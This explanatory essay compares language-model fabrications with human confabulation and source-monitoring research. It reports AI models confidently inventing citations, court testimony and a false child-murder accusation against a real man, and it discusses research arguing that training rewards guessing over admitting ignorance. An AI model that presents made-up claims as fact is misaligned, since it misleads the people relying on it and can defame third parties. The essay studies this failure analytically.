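# Machine fabrication compared with human confabulation and source monitoring

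## What is a machine fabrication?

A machine fabrication is a specific claim that a language model states as fact without grounds for it. Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, are programs that have learned to produce text by training on a very large amount of it. Their fabrications include names, dates, quotations, court testimony and journal references, written in the same fluent prose as the accurate statements around them. Most people who write about AI call them hallucinations. Others prefer confabulation, a clinical word for false memories or explanations that a person produces with no intention to deceive. Unlike "fabrication", both terms imply a guess about what has gone wrong.

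A paper at NeurIPS 2025, a major machine learning conference, cited an article called "Deep learning techniques for avatar-based interaction in virtual environments" by John Smith and Jane Doe, in *IEEE Transactions on Neural Networks and Learning Systems*, volume 32, pages 5600 to 5612. The journal is real, but the article does not exist, and its DOI, the permanent identifier that publishers give to articles, was also invented. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026), which sorts 100 fabricated citations from that conference by type, classifies this one as complete invention.

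In the other example, from August 2024, a Norwegian man named Arve Hjalmar Holmen asked ChatGPT who Arve Hjalmar Holmen was. He had never held public office or been in the news. ChatGPT replied that two of his sons, aged 7 and 10, had died in a pond near the family home in Trondheim in December 2020, and that he was serving 21 years for murdering them and trying to kill a third son. None of this had happened. noyb (2025), the digital rights group that took his case to Norway's data protection authority, pointed out that the answer correctly gave his home town and the number of his sons, and was close on their age gap. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, said the complaint concerned an older version, which it had since improved with web search.

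Inventions like these reach documents that people rely on. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, checked 111 million references in 2.5 million scientific papers. They used the share of untraceable titles before chatbots as a baseline for ordinary mistakes and attributed the later excess to language models. This gave an estimate of 146,932 non-existent citations in 2025 across four collections of papers. Ofonagoro (2026), in *Lawyer Files ChatGPT's False Claims in Murder Appeal*, reported that the New Mexico Supreme Court held a defence lawyer in contempt over a brief containing witnesses and testimony that ChatGPT had made up.

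Fabrication is becoming less common, though only slowly for references. In *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (2026), Topaz, Zhang and colleagues removed one reference from each of 69 biomedical passages and asked the models to supply it without web search. Of 24,518 responses, 55.4% gave a title that matched no paper in any of four bibliographic indexes. For the five models released in 2026, the figure was 35.3%.

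### How a language model produces text

A model reads and writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software around it picks one, usually a likely one, adds it to the end of the text and runs the computation again. The probability of a whole answer w₁, w₂, … wₙ is therefore a product of steps:

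p(w₁ … wₙ | context) = p(w₁ | context) × p(w₂ | context, w₁) × … × p(wₙ | context, w₁ … wₙ₋₁)

A language model usually picks each word partly by chance, so the same question can get different answers. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn.

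The context and the model's weights determine the probabilities at each step. The context is all the text the model is currently processing, including the user's messages, any documents, and whatever the model has already written. The weights are billions of numbers that training has adjusted and that normally stay fixed while the model answers. Information held in the weights is called parametric knowledge. It is not stored as a table with a row for each person and a blank where a birthday is missing.

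In pretraining, the developer adjusts the model's weights until it gives high probability to the token that comes next in an enormous collection of text. The pretrained model can continue a text in the voice of almost any character. In post-training, the developer adjusts the weights further using curated conversations, human ratings of answers and sometimes a written specification of good conduct. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) describes the resulting model as adept at predicting what one particular character, a helpful assistant, would say.

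A language model learns the form of a statement much more easily than its content. *GhostCite* (2026) points out that references follow a rigid template, and a model trained on very many of them can fill each slot with something that fits. News reports of a family murder also follow a template. But a particular fact may occur in the training data once or never, and *Hallucinations in Bibliographic Recommendation* (2025) cites evidence that models are more likely to reproduce what appeared often in training. The model keeps generating text even when it lacks the fact. The probabilities of the possible next tokens always sum to one, so some token will follow "was born on". "I don't know" is a possible continuation, but it shares the total probability with all the dates.

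It is tempting to blame the habit of writing one word at a time. Kalai and colleagues reject that, remarking that human speakers also produce one word at a time, and trace the errors to the fitting itself. Their proof goes through a sorting task. Take a pool of plausible statements, half of them valid and half random errors, and use the language model as the sorter: count a statement as valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. The rate at which the model generates errors then obeys

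err ≥ 2 · err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

where err_iiv is the share of statements the sorter gets wrong (the letters stand for "is it valid"), |V| is the number of valid statements, and δ measures how far the model's total probability for the statements above the threshold departs from their true share. That last term is a kind of calibration error, and pretraining tends to make it small.

Spelling follows patterns, so the sorter does well and misspellings are rare. Birthdays follow no pattern, so the sorter can do little better than guess at random on those absent from the training text. Each person also has 364 wrong dates for one right one, which makes |V|/|E| tiny, so the bound approaches one. A related result is that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, a pretrained model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. Both results hold even when the training text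 contains no errors. A model could avoid these errors by answering "I don't know" to everything or by reciting training documents verbatim, but it would then be a poor model of language, and pretraining is meant to produce a good one.

Post-training could in principle teach a model to admit ignorance, but Kalai and colleagues argue that developers often reward guessing instead, because most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank. Under that rule, a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining. The argument explains the frequency of errors well, but it leaves open whether anything inside the model differs between a birthday it has retained and one it has made up.

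### Activations, probes and steering

Finding such a difference means looking at activations, the numbers that a model computes inside itself while it processes text. At each layer of the network, each token has a long list of these numbers, which can be treated as a point, h, in a space of thousands of dimensions. Unlike the weights, activations change with each text.

A probe is a simple classifier that predicts a property of a text from a model's activations. The researcher collects activations from texts with and without the property, finds a direction w and a constant b such that w·h + b is high for activations h from one group and low for those from the other, and tests the result on new texts. *Whether, Not Which* (2026) found that probes for emotional content worked as well on models before post-training as after it, which suggests that the information was already there after pretraining.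 A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it.

Steering tests whether a model uses a direction in its activations. The researcher adds the direction v to the activations while the model is running, so that h becomes h + αv, and checks whether the output changes as the strength α increases. One simple way to find a direction is to compare the activations when the model plays one character with those when it plays others. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) reports that directions for character traits, found very early in pretraining, still largely worked for steering the finished assistant. If steering along a direction for "I have no record of this" turned confident dates into "I don't know", that would be far better evidence than a probe alone that the model uses that direction.

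### Lying, guessing and repeating an error

To lie is to say something one believes is false. A model would be lying only if some internal state marked its claim as false at the moment the model produced it, and a wrong answer alone is no evidence of such a state. A model may not be lying even if the right answer is somewhere in its weights. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Kim, Gal and colleagues, 2026) shows that rewording the question recovers the correct answer for some errors but never for others. It compares the recoverable errors to the mistake people make when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark. They answer "two" without lying, although they know that the ark was Noah's.

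An open guess, such as "I'm not sure, but perhaps 1 January", lets the reader know that the answer needs checking, whereas a fabrication gives "1 January" without any warning. Researchers often count the two together. Kim and colleagues surveyed 24 people who had written papers on hallucination, and 23 said that confident error and expressed uncertainty should be kept apart, but only four said that their own work had done so. The choice also affects the measured rates. In the test by Topaz and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest fabrication rate, 10.2%, but it declined to answer 52.1% of the time, and 21.3% of the references it did supply were fabricated.

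By this definition, a bare guess that happens to be right is still a fabrication, because the model had no better grounds for it than for the wrong dates. A fabrication can also be just part of a sentence. When the models in the same test named a real paper with a working identifier, they got the author list right only about half the time. When they got it wrong, they typically kept the true first author and invented the rest.

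A repeated error is false but has a source. The British fact-checkers Full Fact (2026) got misinformation from several chatbots when they asked about fake content and false claims already circulating online. Somebody else had made these falsehoods, and the chatbots may have picked them up in training or through a web search.

A single output may not reveal whether a model assembled a false reference from real parts or copied it from the literature. Williamson (2026), in *Tracing the social half-life of a zombie citation*, describes finding a reference to his own article "Education governance and datafication" in a manuscript sent to a journal he edits. He works on those topics and has published in the journal named, but he never wrote the article. A search turned up the same title with a co-author, a different year and a different journal. Tay, in *Why Ghost References Still Haunt Us in 2025*,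 notes that one such entry had gathered 43 citations on Google Scholar, and that ghost references existed before language models did, so we can't safely assume that a model made this one first. Because the reference is already in the literature, a model that prints it today could be copying it rather than assembling it afresh.

Topaz and colleagues could test whether models were copying published fabrications, because 50 of their 69 passages had carried a known fabricated reference in print. The models rarely reproduced those references. The new titles had a mean similarity of 0.34 to the old ones on a scale from 0 to 1, and the identifiers matched 0.1% of the time. The models were mostly inventing references, though these results do not show how.

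### Where the content comes from

Anything a model writes draws on text that others have put in its context, its own earlier output, or its training, and usually on more than one of these. The Holmen answer shows how hard these sources can be to separate. The question supplied a Norwegian name. The figure of 21 years, the longest ordinary prison term in Norway, presumably came from training. The BBC's *Man files complaint after ChatGPT said he killed his children* reports that Holmen had made other searches that day, including one for his brother, which produced several different false stories. Noyb conceded that these could have influenced the answer about his children. If those stories were still in the context, ChatGPT was drawing partly on its own inventions. Nobody outside OpenAI can say where the correct home town came from.

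Each token a model produces becomes part of the context for the next one. Once an answer has mentioned a "tragic event", the likely continuations are tragic. When a model elaborates on its own early mistake, researchers call it snowballing. Markers in the text show where the user's turn ends and the model's begins, but the model processes both with the same computation.

A model's context can also contradict what it learned in training. *KARLA* (2026), a paper on connecting models to a database of facts, includes a test with deliberately altered entries. In one case, the model had the altered entry in its context but gave the answer it had memorised for the original. If it had been asked where that answer came from, "the database" would have been a natural but false reply. A statement of where an answer came from is a source report, and it can be right or wrong whether or not the answer is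 correct.

### Two ways of going wrong

A person who hallucinates has an experience like perceiving something that is not there. A person who confabulates produces a memory or explanation and mistakes it for a genuine one. One influential but disputed theory attributes confabulation to a failure of source monitoring, the process of judging where remembered information came from. The main question is whether a machine fabrication is more like perceiving something absent or producing content without registering its origin. This comparison concerns how the error arises and does not require that a model has experiences.

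A model's closest equivalent to perception is its processing of the context. If fabrication were like hallucination, the error should occur in that processing. Activations would represent a passage or a name as present in the text when it was absent, much as they represent text that is present, and correcting that representation would remove the false claim. Some errors do look like misreadings. When asked how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered "2" or "3" in ten trials, even though the word was in the prompt. But the invented birthdays and the Holmen story were answers to short questions that contained nothing to misread.

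The other answer predicts that invented content comes out of the same process as recalled content and is made of the same materials, as the Williamson reference seems to be. Source reports should go wrong in systematic ways, with a model mistaking its own words for a user's, or something memorised for something it has just read, and more often when the two are alike. Asking the model where a claim came from should help more than asking about the claim's content.

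Evidence from the model's activations will be the hardest to interpret. If the activations differ between recalled and invented answers, but the model states both with equal confidence, then it has information about their origin that doesn't control what it writes, which is close to a failure of monitoring. If that information does control the output, and the model still gives the unsupported answer because training rewarded it, bluffing is the better comparison. If the activations don't differ, the model has no information about origin to monitor, and the likeness to human memory would be mostly superficial.

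## How do people work out where a memory came from?

In 1981 the psychologists Marcia Johnson and Carol Raye used the term reality monitoring for how people distinguish memories of things they perceived from memories of things they only thought or imagined. They also asked why people sometimes confuse the two. In *Source Monitoring* (1993), Johnson, Hashtroudi and Lindsay widened the question to all origins of memories, including which of two friends told a story or whether an idea was one's own. Reality monitoring became one form of source monitoring, and their account of how people make these judgements is known as the source monitoring framework.

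The framework was partly a way to organise findings psychologists already had. Johnson and Mitchell describe several in an encyclopedia entry also titled *Source Monitoring*. People who heard that a man dropped a delicate glass pitcher often remembered hearing that he broke it. People who had waited briefly in an office tended to remember books that were not there, since offices usually have books, and to forget a skull that was. In a 1978 study by Elizabeth Loftus and colleagues, people sometimes remembered a detail as part of an event when they had picked it up from questions asked afterwards. In each case, people had inferred the false detail, expected it or heard it from a questioner, and later took it for something they had witnessed.

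### A memory without a label

The framework's central claim is that people normally infer a memory's origin from the features that come to mind, rather than reading it from a label stored with the memory. Some features are perceptual, such as a colour or the pitch of a voice. Others concern the time and place, the meaning of what happened, or the accompanying emotion. Johnson and her colleagues also include traces of "cognitive operations", the mental work of reasoning something out or picturing it.

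On average, memories of perceived events have more sensory and spatial detail, and memories of imagined events have more traces of mental work. In *Monitoring what is real*, Garrison, Bond and colleagues (2017) give the example of someone who remembers a news story with sound but no pictures. That person would probably conclude that the story came from the radio rather than television, and could do so without having stored the fact that the radio was on.

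The inference can fail because memories of real and imagined events differ only on average. Some dreams are more vivid than some waking events, and people only half-notice much of what happens to them. Johnson and Mitchell treat it as a basic tenet that accurate and inaccurate source judgements come from the same mechanisms. On this account, someone with an undamaged memory can mistake an unusually vivid dream for a real event while judging its source in the usual way.

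In three studies reported in *Reality monitoring of physically similar and conceptually related objects*, Henkel and Franklin found that people were more likely to claim they had seen an object they had only imagined if it looked like, or was related in meaning to, something they had seen. The errors increased with the number of seen objects that the imagined one resembled. Garrison and colleagues describe a similar result with sound. People who imagined words in a particular speaker's voice were later more likely to claim they had heard that speaker say them than people who imagined the words in their own voice. Similarity should matter little if memories carried labels, because having seen a similar object would not change the label on an imagined one.

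### Fast judgements and slow checks

Suppose someone wonders at noon whether they took their medication this morning or only thought about taking it. They recall some features, perhaps the kitchen, the bottle and a tablet in their palm. Which features they recall depends partly on how much attention they were paying that morning, since a distracted person may have stored the action without linking it firmly to a time and place.

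The person then compares those features with what they expect a real memory of taking a pill to be like. A clear image of the tablet is evidence that they took it, but poor evidence if they take the same pill every day, because the image could come from yesterday. If the evidence as a whole meets the standard they are applying, they conclude that they took the pill. Johnson and Mitchell call such judgements heuristic when they are made quickly and without any sense of reasoning, as they usually are.

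Sometimes a slower, more deliberate check follows. In their example, someone vividly remembers Frank talking to Paul at a party, then recalls that Frank was out of town that night. The memory may stay just as vivid, but the person no longer believes it. People can also check a memory against outside evidence. Garrison and colleagues mention a train ticket, and the person with the pills could count the tablets left in the bottle.

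People tend to make the slow check when a mistake would have serious consequences, and skip it for most everyday remembering. The check also needs time and attention, so people make more source errors when they have to answer quickly or while doing something else. It takes people longer to tell whether they saw or imagined an item than to recognise it.

Beliefs about memory also affect where people think a memory came from. People often assume that they would remember having thought of something themselves, so when an item seems familiar but they don't remember thinking of it, they credit it to somebody else. Psychologists call this the "it had to be you" effect. The assumption is a reasonable rule of thumb, but it biases errors toward crediting other people with one's own ideas.

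Garrison and colleagues tested for such a bias in 45 healthy adults, using familiar word pairs such as "Laurel and Hardy". Participants saw or heard some pairs in full. For other pairs, they got only the first word and a cue to the second, which they had to supply. They then said each completed pair aloud or silently. Later they got the first word again and had to say whether they had perceived the second word, imagined it, or never met the pair in the experiment.

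Participants more often mistook imagined words for perceived ones than the reverse. They were also worse at judging the source when they had heard the word pairs than when they had read them. The researchers had predicted this because they thought silently saying a word is more like hearing it than like seeing it in print. The size of the bias is harder to interpret. The researchers measured it as a share of all the errors on each kind of word, including forgotten words, and people forgot more of the perceived words than of the imagined ones. This alone would make "imagined" responses a smaller share of the errors on perceived words.

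### Sensitivity and criterion

A person may misjudge where a memory came from because they have poor evidence about its source or because they have a low standard for accepting that evidence. A count of errors cannot distinguish between the two, but researchers can measure each separately using signal detection theory, a method for analysing decisions made on uncertain evidence.

In a hypothetical experiment, someone hears half the words on a list and imagines the other half. When tested, they answer "heard" for 80% of the words they heard and 30% of the words they imagined. According to the theory, every remembered word comes with some amount of evidence that it was heard. The amounts for heard and imagined words form two overlapping bell curves of equal width, with the curve for heard words centred on a higher value. The person answers "heard" whenever the evidence exceeds a cut-off.

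Let H be the proportion of heard words called "heard" and F the proportion of imagined words called "heard". The function z converts a proportion into a distance from the centre of a bell curve, in standard deviations, so that z(0.50) is 0, z(0.80) is 0.842 and z(0.30) is −0.524. Then

d′ = z(H) − z(F) = 0.842 + 0.524 ≈ 1.37

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)] = −½ (0.842 − 0.524) ≈ −0.16

The first number, d′ (pronounced "d prime"), measures the person's sensitivity as the distance between the centres of the two curves, here 1.37 standard deviations. A person with a d′ of zero would call imagined words "heard" as often as heard ones, and so could not tell them apart.

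The second number, c, is the criterion, which is the position of the cut-off relative to the midpoint between the curves. A value of zero would mean no preference for either answer. Here it is slightly negative, so the person leans towards "heard" and accepts somewhat weak evidence for it. If the same person moved the cut-off up to c = 0.5, they would answer "heard" for only about 12% of imagined words and about 57% of heard words. They would make fewer false claims to have heard something, but their d′ would still be 1.37, so their memory for the source would be no better.

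In this framework, sensitivity depends on how well the available features distinguish one source from another, and the criterion depends on how much evidence the person demands. A vivid imagination or poor attention to the event reduces sensitivity, while haste or low stakes can relax the criterion.

### Becoming famous overnight

A familiar name is often famous, but it may be familiar only because one read it recently. Jacoby, Woloshyn and Kelley (1989), in *Becoming Famous Without Being Recognized*, used this ambiguity to produce source errors in students with normal memories. In their second experiment, 40 students read aloud a list of made-up or obscure names, such as Sebastian Weisdorf. Half of the students also listened to a stream of digits and pressed a key at every run of three odd numbers. The researchers then told everyone that none of the names on the list was famous.

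Next, the students judged whether each of a set of names was famous. The set included non-famous names from the list, new non-famous names, and the names of moderately famous people such as Minnie Pearl and Christopher Wren. Any student who remembered reading a name on the list could safely reject it. The percentages of names that students called famous were as follows.

| Attention while reading | Famous names | New non-famous names | Non-famous names read earlier |
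|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 62% | 31% | 19% |
| Divided | 49% | 17% | 27% |

Having read a name with full attention made students less likely to call it famous, because they often remembered the list, but having read it while listening for digits made them more likely to call it famous. In a separate test, students who had read the names with full attention recognised 63% of them, compared with 30% for those who had been distracted. The distracted students still found the names familiar and, without the memory of the list, mistook that familiarity for fame.

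Sensitivity and criterion help rule out the simpler explanation that distracted students were readier to call any name famous. With famous names as the signal and new non-famous names as the noise, d′ calculated from the percentages is about 0.80 for full attention and 0.93 for divided attention, a difference too small to be reliable. The criterion c is about 0.10 for full attention and 0.49 for divided attention. The distracted students were therefore stricter, perhaps because they knew they remembered the list poorly, but they were still misled.

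In a third experiment, all the students read the list with full attention, but half had to listen for digits while judging fame. These distracted students called 28% of the old names famous, against 14% of the new ones. The students who judged fame with full attention called 13% of the old names famous and 18% of the new ones. Both groups had studied the names in the same way, so the distraction interfered with checking the source, not with storing it. This fits the framework's distinction between fast and slow judgements well. But the effect was probably not the same for everyone. The researchers excluded 11 students who missed too many digit runs, and those students' fame judgements looked like those of people with full attention. Jacoby himself could not do both tasks, because he could not stop trying to recognise the names.

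### Whose idea was it?

People also lose track of who produced an idea. In unconscious plagiarism, or cryptomnesia, someone presents another person's idea as their own without realising it. In the usual laboratory method, which Alan Brown and Dana Murphy introduced in 1989, members of a group take turns giving answers to a problem, such as naming kinds of fruit. Later each person tries to recall only their own answers, and then to think of new ones. People regularly include answers that somebody else gave. *Eliciting cryptomnesia* (1993) describes the same error in people who took turns with a computer at finding words in puzzles. They plagiarised considerably more than Brown and Murphy's participants had.

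Part of this might be deliberate guessing. Brown and Murphy required people to recall as many answers as they had originally given, so someone who ran out might have filled the gaps with answers they suspected were not theirs. *Giving and stealing ideas in memory* (Hollins, Lange and colleagues, 2016) removed this requirement. In one of its experiments, people worked in pairs and each named eight members of eight categories, including sports, furniture and kitchen utensils. They came back alone after a day and again after a week, and were tested on a different half of the categories each time. They wrote whatever they remembered in two columns, one for their own answers and one for their partner's.

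Participants put 9.4% of the partner's answers that they recalled in their own column after a day, and 22.1% after a week. They also made the opposite error, putting 6.3% of their own recalled answers in the partner's column after a day and 17.2% after a week. The difference between the two kinds of error was not statistically reliable, though with only 19 people completing the experiment, a small bias could have gone unnoticed. Still, the results don't support the idea that unconscious plagiarism is mainly a form of self-flattery.

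In other experiments, the researchers asked people to recall only one person's answers at a time. People made more errors when trying to recall their partner's answers than their own. This appears to be partly because people remember their own answers better, so more of those come to mind during either task and have to be rejected when the task is to recall their partner's. In a final experiment, people reported everything that came to mind and marked which answers belonged to the person in question. Errors increased after a delay entirely because people had become worse at the marking. *Claiming hidden memories as one's own ideas*, a review of two decades of such research, concludes that the source monitoring framework gives the most plausible explanation.

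### Words nobody said

In another well-known error, people who hear a list that includes "thread", "haystack" and "sharp" often remember hearing "needle", which was not on it. Psychologists produce this error with the Deese-Roediger-McDermott procedure, named after James Deese, who reported such errors in 1959, and Henry Roediger and Kathleen McDermott, who revived his method in 1995. According to the source monitoring framework, the listener thinks of "needle" while hearing the list and later mistakes the thought for a word that somebody said.

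That explanation does not easily account for results from very fast lists. *Creating False Memories of Words With or Without Recognition of List Items* describes showing people words for two seconds, a quarter of a second or 20 milliseconds each. People falsely recognised the related words at all three speeds. At the fastest speed, they hardly had time to read the list, let alone think of "needle" and store the thought. The list may instead make "needle" seem familiar when it appears at the test, much as reading Sebastian Weisdorf's name did for that name. A supporter of the framework can still call this a source error, since the person misjudges where the familiarity comes from, but the person would not be confusing a remembered thought with a remembered sound. The word lists show that people can sincerely remember something that did not happen, but they are weaker evidence about how the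 mistake arises.

### Evidence from brain imaging

If people evaluate their memories before assigning them a source, the main candidate for the brain area involved is the anterior medial prefrontal cortex, behind the middle of the forehead. Damage to frontal regions can cause severe source errors, including the false memories of confabulating patients. Many imaging studies have found that the anterior medial area responds differently when people remember something they imagined than when they remember something they perceived. But a number of these studies examined only that area, so they could not have found differences elsewhere.

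In *The neural signature of reality‐monitoring*, Lavallé, Brunelin and colleagues (2023) combined only studies that had analysed the whole brain, and found nine, with 172 healthy participants in total. They compared brain activity when people remembered items they had generated themselves with activity when they remembered items from an external source. Under a lenient statistical threshold, remembering self-generated items was associated with more activity in the right anterior medial prefrontal cortex, part of the left cerebellum and a small area near the junction of the left temporal and parietal lobes. It was also associated with less activity in several other areas.

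A whole-brain analysis makes thousands of comparisons, some of which will look significant by chance. After the researchers corrected for this, only one result remained significant, a decrease in activity in the connections of the right anterior thalamus, a structure deep in the brain that belongs to a memory circuit. The prefrontal result was no longer significant. Nine small studies can easily miss a real effect, and brain stimulation and neurofeedback experiments provide separate evidence that the prefrontal area contributes to reality monitoring. But the combined imaging evidence for it is weaker than its prominence in the literature suggests. A map of active regions also could not show whether people infer a source or look it up, since either process would involve activity somewhere in the brain.

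### Can a source be remembered directly?

People often seem to remember a source without having to infer it. A person may remember that their sister told them the news, along with her voice and the room they were in. On a rival view, memory stores a link between the item and its source, and people often retrieve that link directly, inferring or guessing only when retrieval fails. Some statistical models of source memory make this assumption, with one probability for remembering the source and others for guessing it.

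Symeonidou and Kuhlmann (2021), in *A novel paradigm to assess storage of sources in memory*, found that people often store more about a source than an ordinary test reveals. Their 146 participants heard words from two speakers. In the first test, they saw each word in print and said which speaker, if either, had spoken it. In the second, straight afterwards, they heard each word in one voice and then the other before answering. They identified the speaker better in the second test, especially when the two speakers were alike. Some participants had originally heard every word twice in the same voice, which helped them only in the second test. The details of the voice must already have been in memory, but printed words were not enough to bring them back.

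The experiment does not refute the framework, and the paper does not present it as a challenge. A replayed voice gives people a perceptual feature to compare with the one in memory, and under the framework, people judge sources by making such comparisons. A stored voice is also not quite a label, since the person still has to recognise whose it is. The two views differ mainly over whether people still have to work out the source once the right details come to mind.

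A stronger case for direct retrieval comes from a 2014 experiment by Hunt and Smith, which Hollins and colleagues describe. People studied two lists of words and then had to recognise the words from only one of them. When they had studied both lists in the same way and had to answer quickly, they could not tell the lists apart. But they could do so, even at speed, when they had judged the category of each word on one list and the pleasantness of each word on the other. Hunt and Smith concluded that the distinctive task let people limit their search to the right list from the outset, leaving little to check. A defender of the framework could answer that a fast heuristic judgement would also use traces of judging pleasantness, so speed alone can't decide between the two explanations.

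The safest version of the framework's claim is a modest one, that people infer a source when the details they retrieve fit more than one, as with Henkel and Franklin's imagined objects and the familiar names, but that distinctive details can sometimes identify the source almost at once. People who report the wrong source may also still have a record of the right one, since some of those who named the wrong speaker from a printed word could pick the right one as soon as they heard the voices.

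## Why do some patients confabulate?

Schnider (2013), in *Orbitofrontal Reality Filtering*, describes two women in hospital who believed they had to work. One, a retired psychiatrist, had a burst artery beneath the front of her brain. She was convinced she worked at the clinic and repeatedly walked out of therapy sessions because she thought she had to see patients. The other, a young lawyer with limbic encephalitis, an inflammation of brain regions that serve memory, searched desperately for her files because she thought she was due in court. Schnider remarks that the hospital around them should have shown them they were wrong. Both had lost track of which part of their lives they were in, whereas healthy people who make source errors usually get one detail wrong, such as who said a word.

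Dalla Barba and La Corte (2015), in *A neurophenomenological model for the role of the hippocampus in temporal consciousness*, use the case of a patient, MG, to show that most confabulations pass for true memories with anyone who doesn't know the patient. While waiting for a brain scan, MG told the radiologist that he had come to the hospital with a friend who was entering the neurology department. He said the friend's neurologist had noticed that MG had problems too and had sent him for a scan. The radiologist suspected nothing, but there was no friend. Another of their patients, aged 67, said that her illness had begun with a sore throat, that she couldn't go to school and that her mother had called the doctor.

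That woman had Korsakoff's syndrome, a severe memory disorder that the Russian psychiatrist Sergei Korsakoff described in malnourished heavy drinkers in the late 19th century. Doctors now more often report confabulation after a burst aneurysm (a bulge in the wall of an artery), a head injury or encephalitis. Patients who confabulate usually have amnesia and retain little of what happens to them. But amnesia can't fully explain confabulation, because many equally forgetful patients do not confabulate.

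### Kinds of confabulation

In 1901 the German psychiatrist Karl Bonhoeffer distinguished "momentary" confabulations, which patients produce when a question or situation calls for a reply, from "fantastic" ones, which are implausible. He also called the momentary kind confabulations "out of embarrassment", a name that implies a motive. In 1972 Berlyne kept the two kinds and defined confabulation as falsified memory in a fully conscious person whose amnesia has a physical cause. In 1987 Michael Kopelman instead distinguished provoked confabulations, which a question or memory test elicits, from spontaneous ones, which patients offer unprompted.

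Kopelman's distinction is influential but hard to apply, because an examiner can never be certain that they didn't prompt a confabulation. Schnider, von Daniken and Gutbrod (1996), in *The mechanisms of spontaneous and provoked confabulations*, therefore identified spontaneous confabulators by their actions. A man who said he was going to address parliament counted as one only if he took some step towards it, such as packing a suitcase. They measured provoked confabulation by counting intrusions, the wrong words a patient adds when recalling a word list.

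In one study of 16 patients with severe amnesia, six had acted on a confabulation. One of the six, a 58-year-old woman, added no wrong words when recalling a word list. But she walked into another patient's room, saying it was her living room, and left a test session to watch her children playing on the terrace, although her children were all adults. A 42-year-old woman added 37 wrong words, but she knew where she was and never confabulated in conversation. Since each problem can occur without the other, spontaneous confabulation is not simply a severe form of provoked confabulation.

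Schnider later proposed four types of confabulation. In *Forms of confabulation*, Nahum, Bouzerda-Wahlen and colleagues (2012) looked for all four in 29 patients with amnesia and compared them with the patients' results on other tests. Two of those tests measured what Schnider calls reality filtering, the ability to sense whether a memory applies to the present.

| Type | What the patient does | Associated test results |
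|---|---|---|
| Intrusions | Adds wrong words when recalling a list | None in particular |
| Momentary | Gives false answers or remarks in conversation | Inflexible thinking, a tendency to fill gaps, failure on one reality-filtering test |
| Behaviourally spontaneous | Acts on false beliefs and is confused about time, place or situation | Failure on both reality-filtering tests |
| Fantastic | Tells nonsensical or impossible stories | Widespread impairment, in the only patient |

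Ten of the 29 patients were behaviourally spontaneous confabulators. Five of them had repeatedly tried to leave the ward to go to work. The one fantastic confabulator, a 34-year-old man, said that a helicopter full of armed soldiers had landed in his garden to kill him because he was a spy. The types overlap, since people who act on their confabulations also voice them. Nahum and colleagues treat the behaviourally spontaneous type as a special case of the momentary one. Theorists disagree partly because they are explaining different patients.

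### Filling gaps

According to the oldest explanation, patients invent something to avoid the embarrassment of not remembering. Schnider and colleagues tested this by mixing 15 questions about real people, places and words, such as "Who is Prince Charles?", with 15 about invented ones, such as "Who is Princess Lolita?" A patient who fills every gap in memory should answer the invented questions too.

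Nine of the 15 patients who took the test answered none of the made-up questions. On average, healthy people answered 0.8 of them, spontaneous confabulators 3.2 and the other patients 1.1. These differences were not statistically significant, but only five spontaneous confabulators took the test, and two of them answered more made-up questions than any healthy person did. The result is evidence against gap-filling as a general explanation, but it doesn't rule it out in particular patients.

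The psychologist Gianfranco Dalla Barba's confabulation questionnaire includes questions to which the right answer is "I don't know", such as what the patient did on a particular day many years ago. He has reported that confabulating patients usually give that answer. A patient who says "I don't know" about a distant date but claims to have gone to work yesterday is not inventing an answer whenever memory fails. Presumably, a memory of going to work comes to mind when he thinks about yesterday, and nothing comes to mind for the distant date.

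Gap-filling has more support as an explanation of momentary confabulation, because Nahum and colleagues found an association between the two. But only four of the 15 patients with scores on both questionnaires had answered any made-up question, so the association depends on very few people.

Kalai and colleagues blame many of language models' fabrications on rewarded guessing. This guessing looks much more like gap-filling than like the psychiatrist's belief that she was at work. If guessing is the main cause, patients who act on their confabulations are a poor model for machine fabrication.

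### The repeated-picture test

Schnider and colleagues also devised a test that distinguished spontaneous confabulators from other patients with amnesia. They showed patients a series of 120 pictures, in which eight pictures appeared six times each and another 72 appeared once. For each picture, the patient had to say whether it had already appeared in the series.

Patients can do well in this first run by relying on familiarity. If a picture seems familiar, it probably appeared a few minutes earlier, so "yes" is a good answer. Patients need to have stored something about the pictures, but they don't need to know when they saw them.

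An hour later, the patients did a second run with the same pictures, but a different set of eight recurred. The researchers told them to forget the first run and report only repetitions within the second. A picture appearing for the first time in the second run could already seem familiar, so answering from familiarity alone could produce a wrong "yes". The patients had to sense whether the familiarity came from this run or the earlier one.

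The researchers scored the change between runs as

score = FP₂/hits₂ − FP₁/hits₁

where hits are correct "yes" answers, FP are false positives (a "yes" to a picture that had not yet appeared in that run), and the numbers 1 and 2 refer to the runs. A patient with 32 hits and 8 false positives in the first run, then 30 hits and 24 false positives in the second, would score 24/30 − 8/32 = 0.55.

All five spontaneous confabulators who took the test scored higher than every other patient and every healthy participant. The other patients scored no differently from healthy people, although their amnesia was as severe as the confabulators'. In the first run, the two groups of patients had performed about equally well, and some of the confabulators had scored in the normal range. The confabulators had stored the pictures, but they had trouble when they had to tell one encounter with a picture from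 another.

Dividing by hits only roughly corrects for a general tendency to say "yes". The patient in the example starts with a sensitivity (d′) of about 2.1. If that stayed the same in the second run and the patient only lowered the criterion by half a standard deviation, there would be about 36 hits and 17 false positives, and the score would still be about 0.2. A laxer standard could therefore account for part of a confabulator's score. A strict standard can also hide the problem altogether, as with a patient Schnider mentions who was so wary of the second run that he denied every repetition. He showed the usual pattern of errors only when the researchers repeated the test and told him that correct "yes" answers would count too.

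Later results make it unlikely that the test measures only a readiness to say "yes". Patients with more false positives were also more confused about the date, the place and their situation. As individual patients got better at the test, they stopped confabulating and became oriented again.

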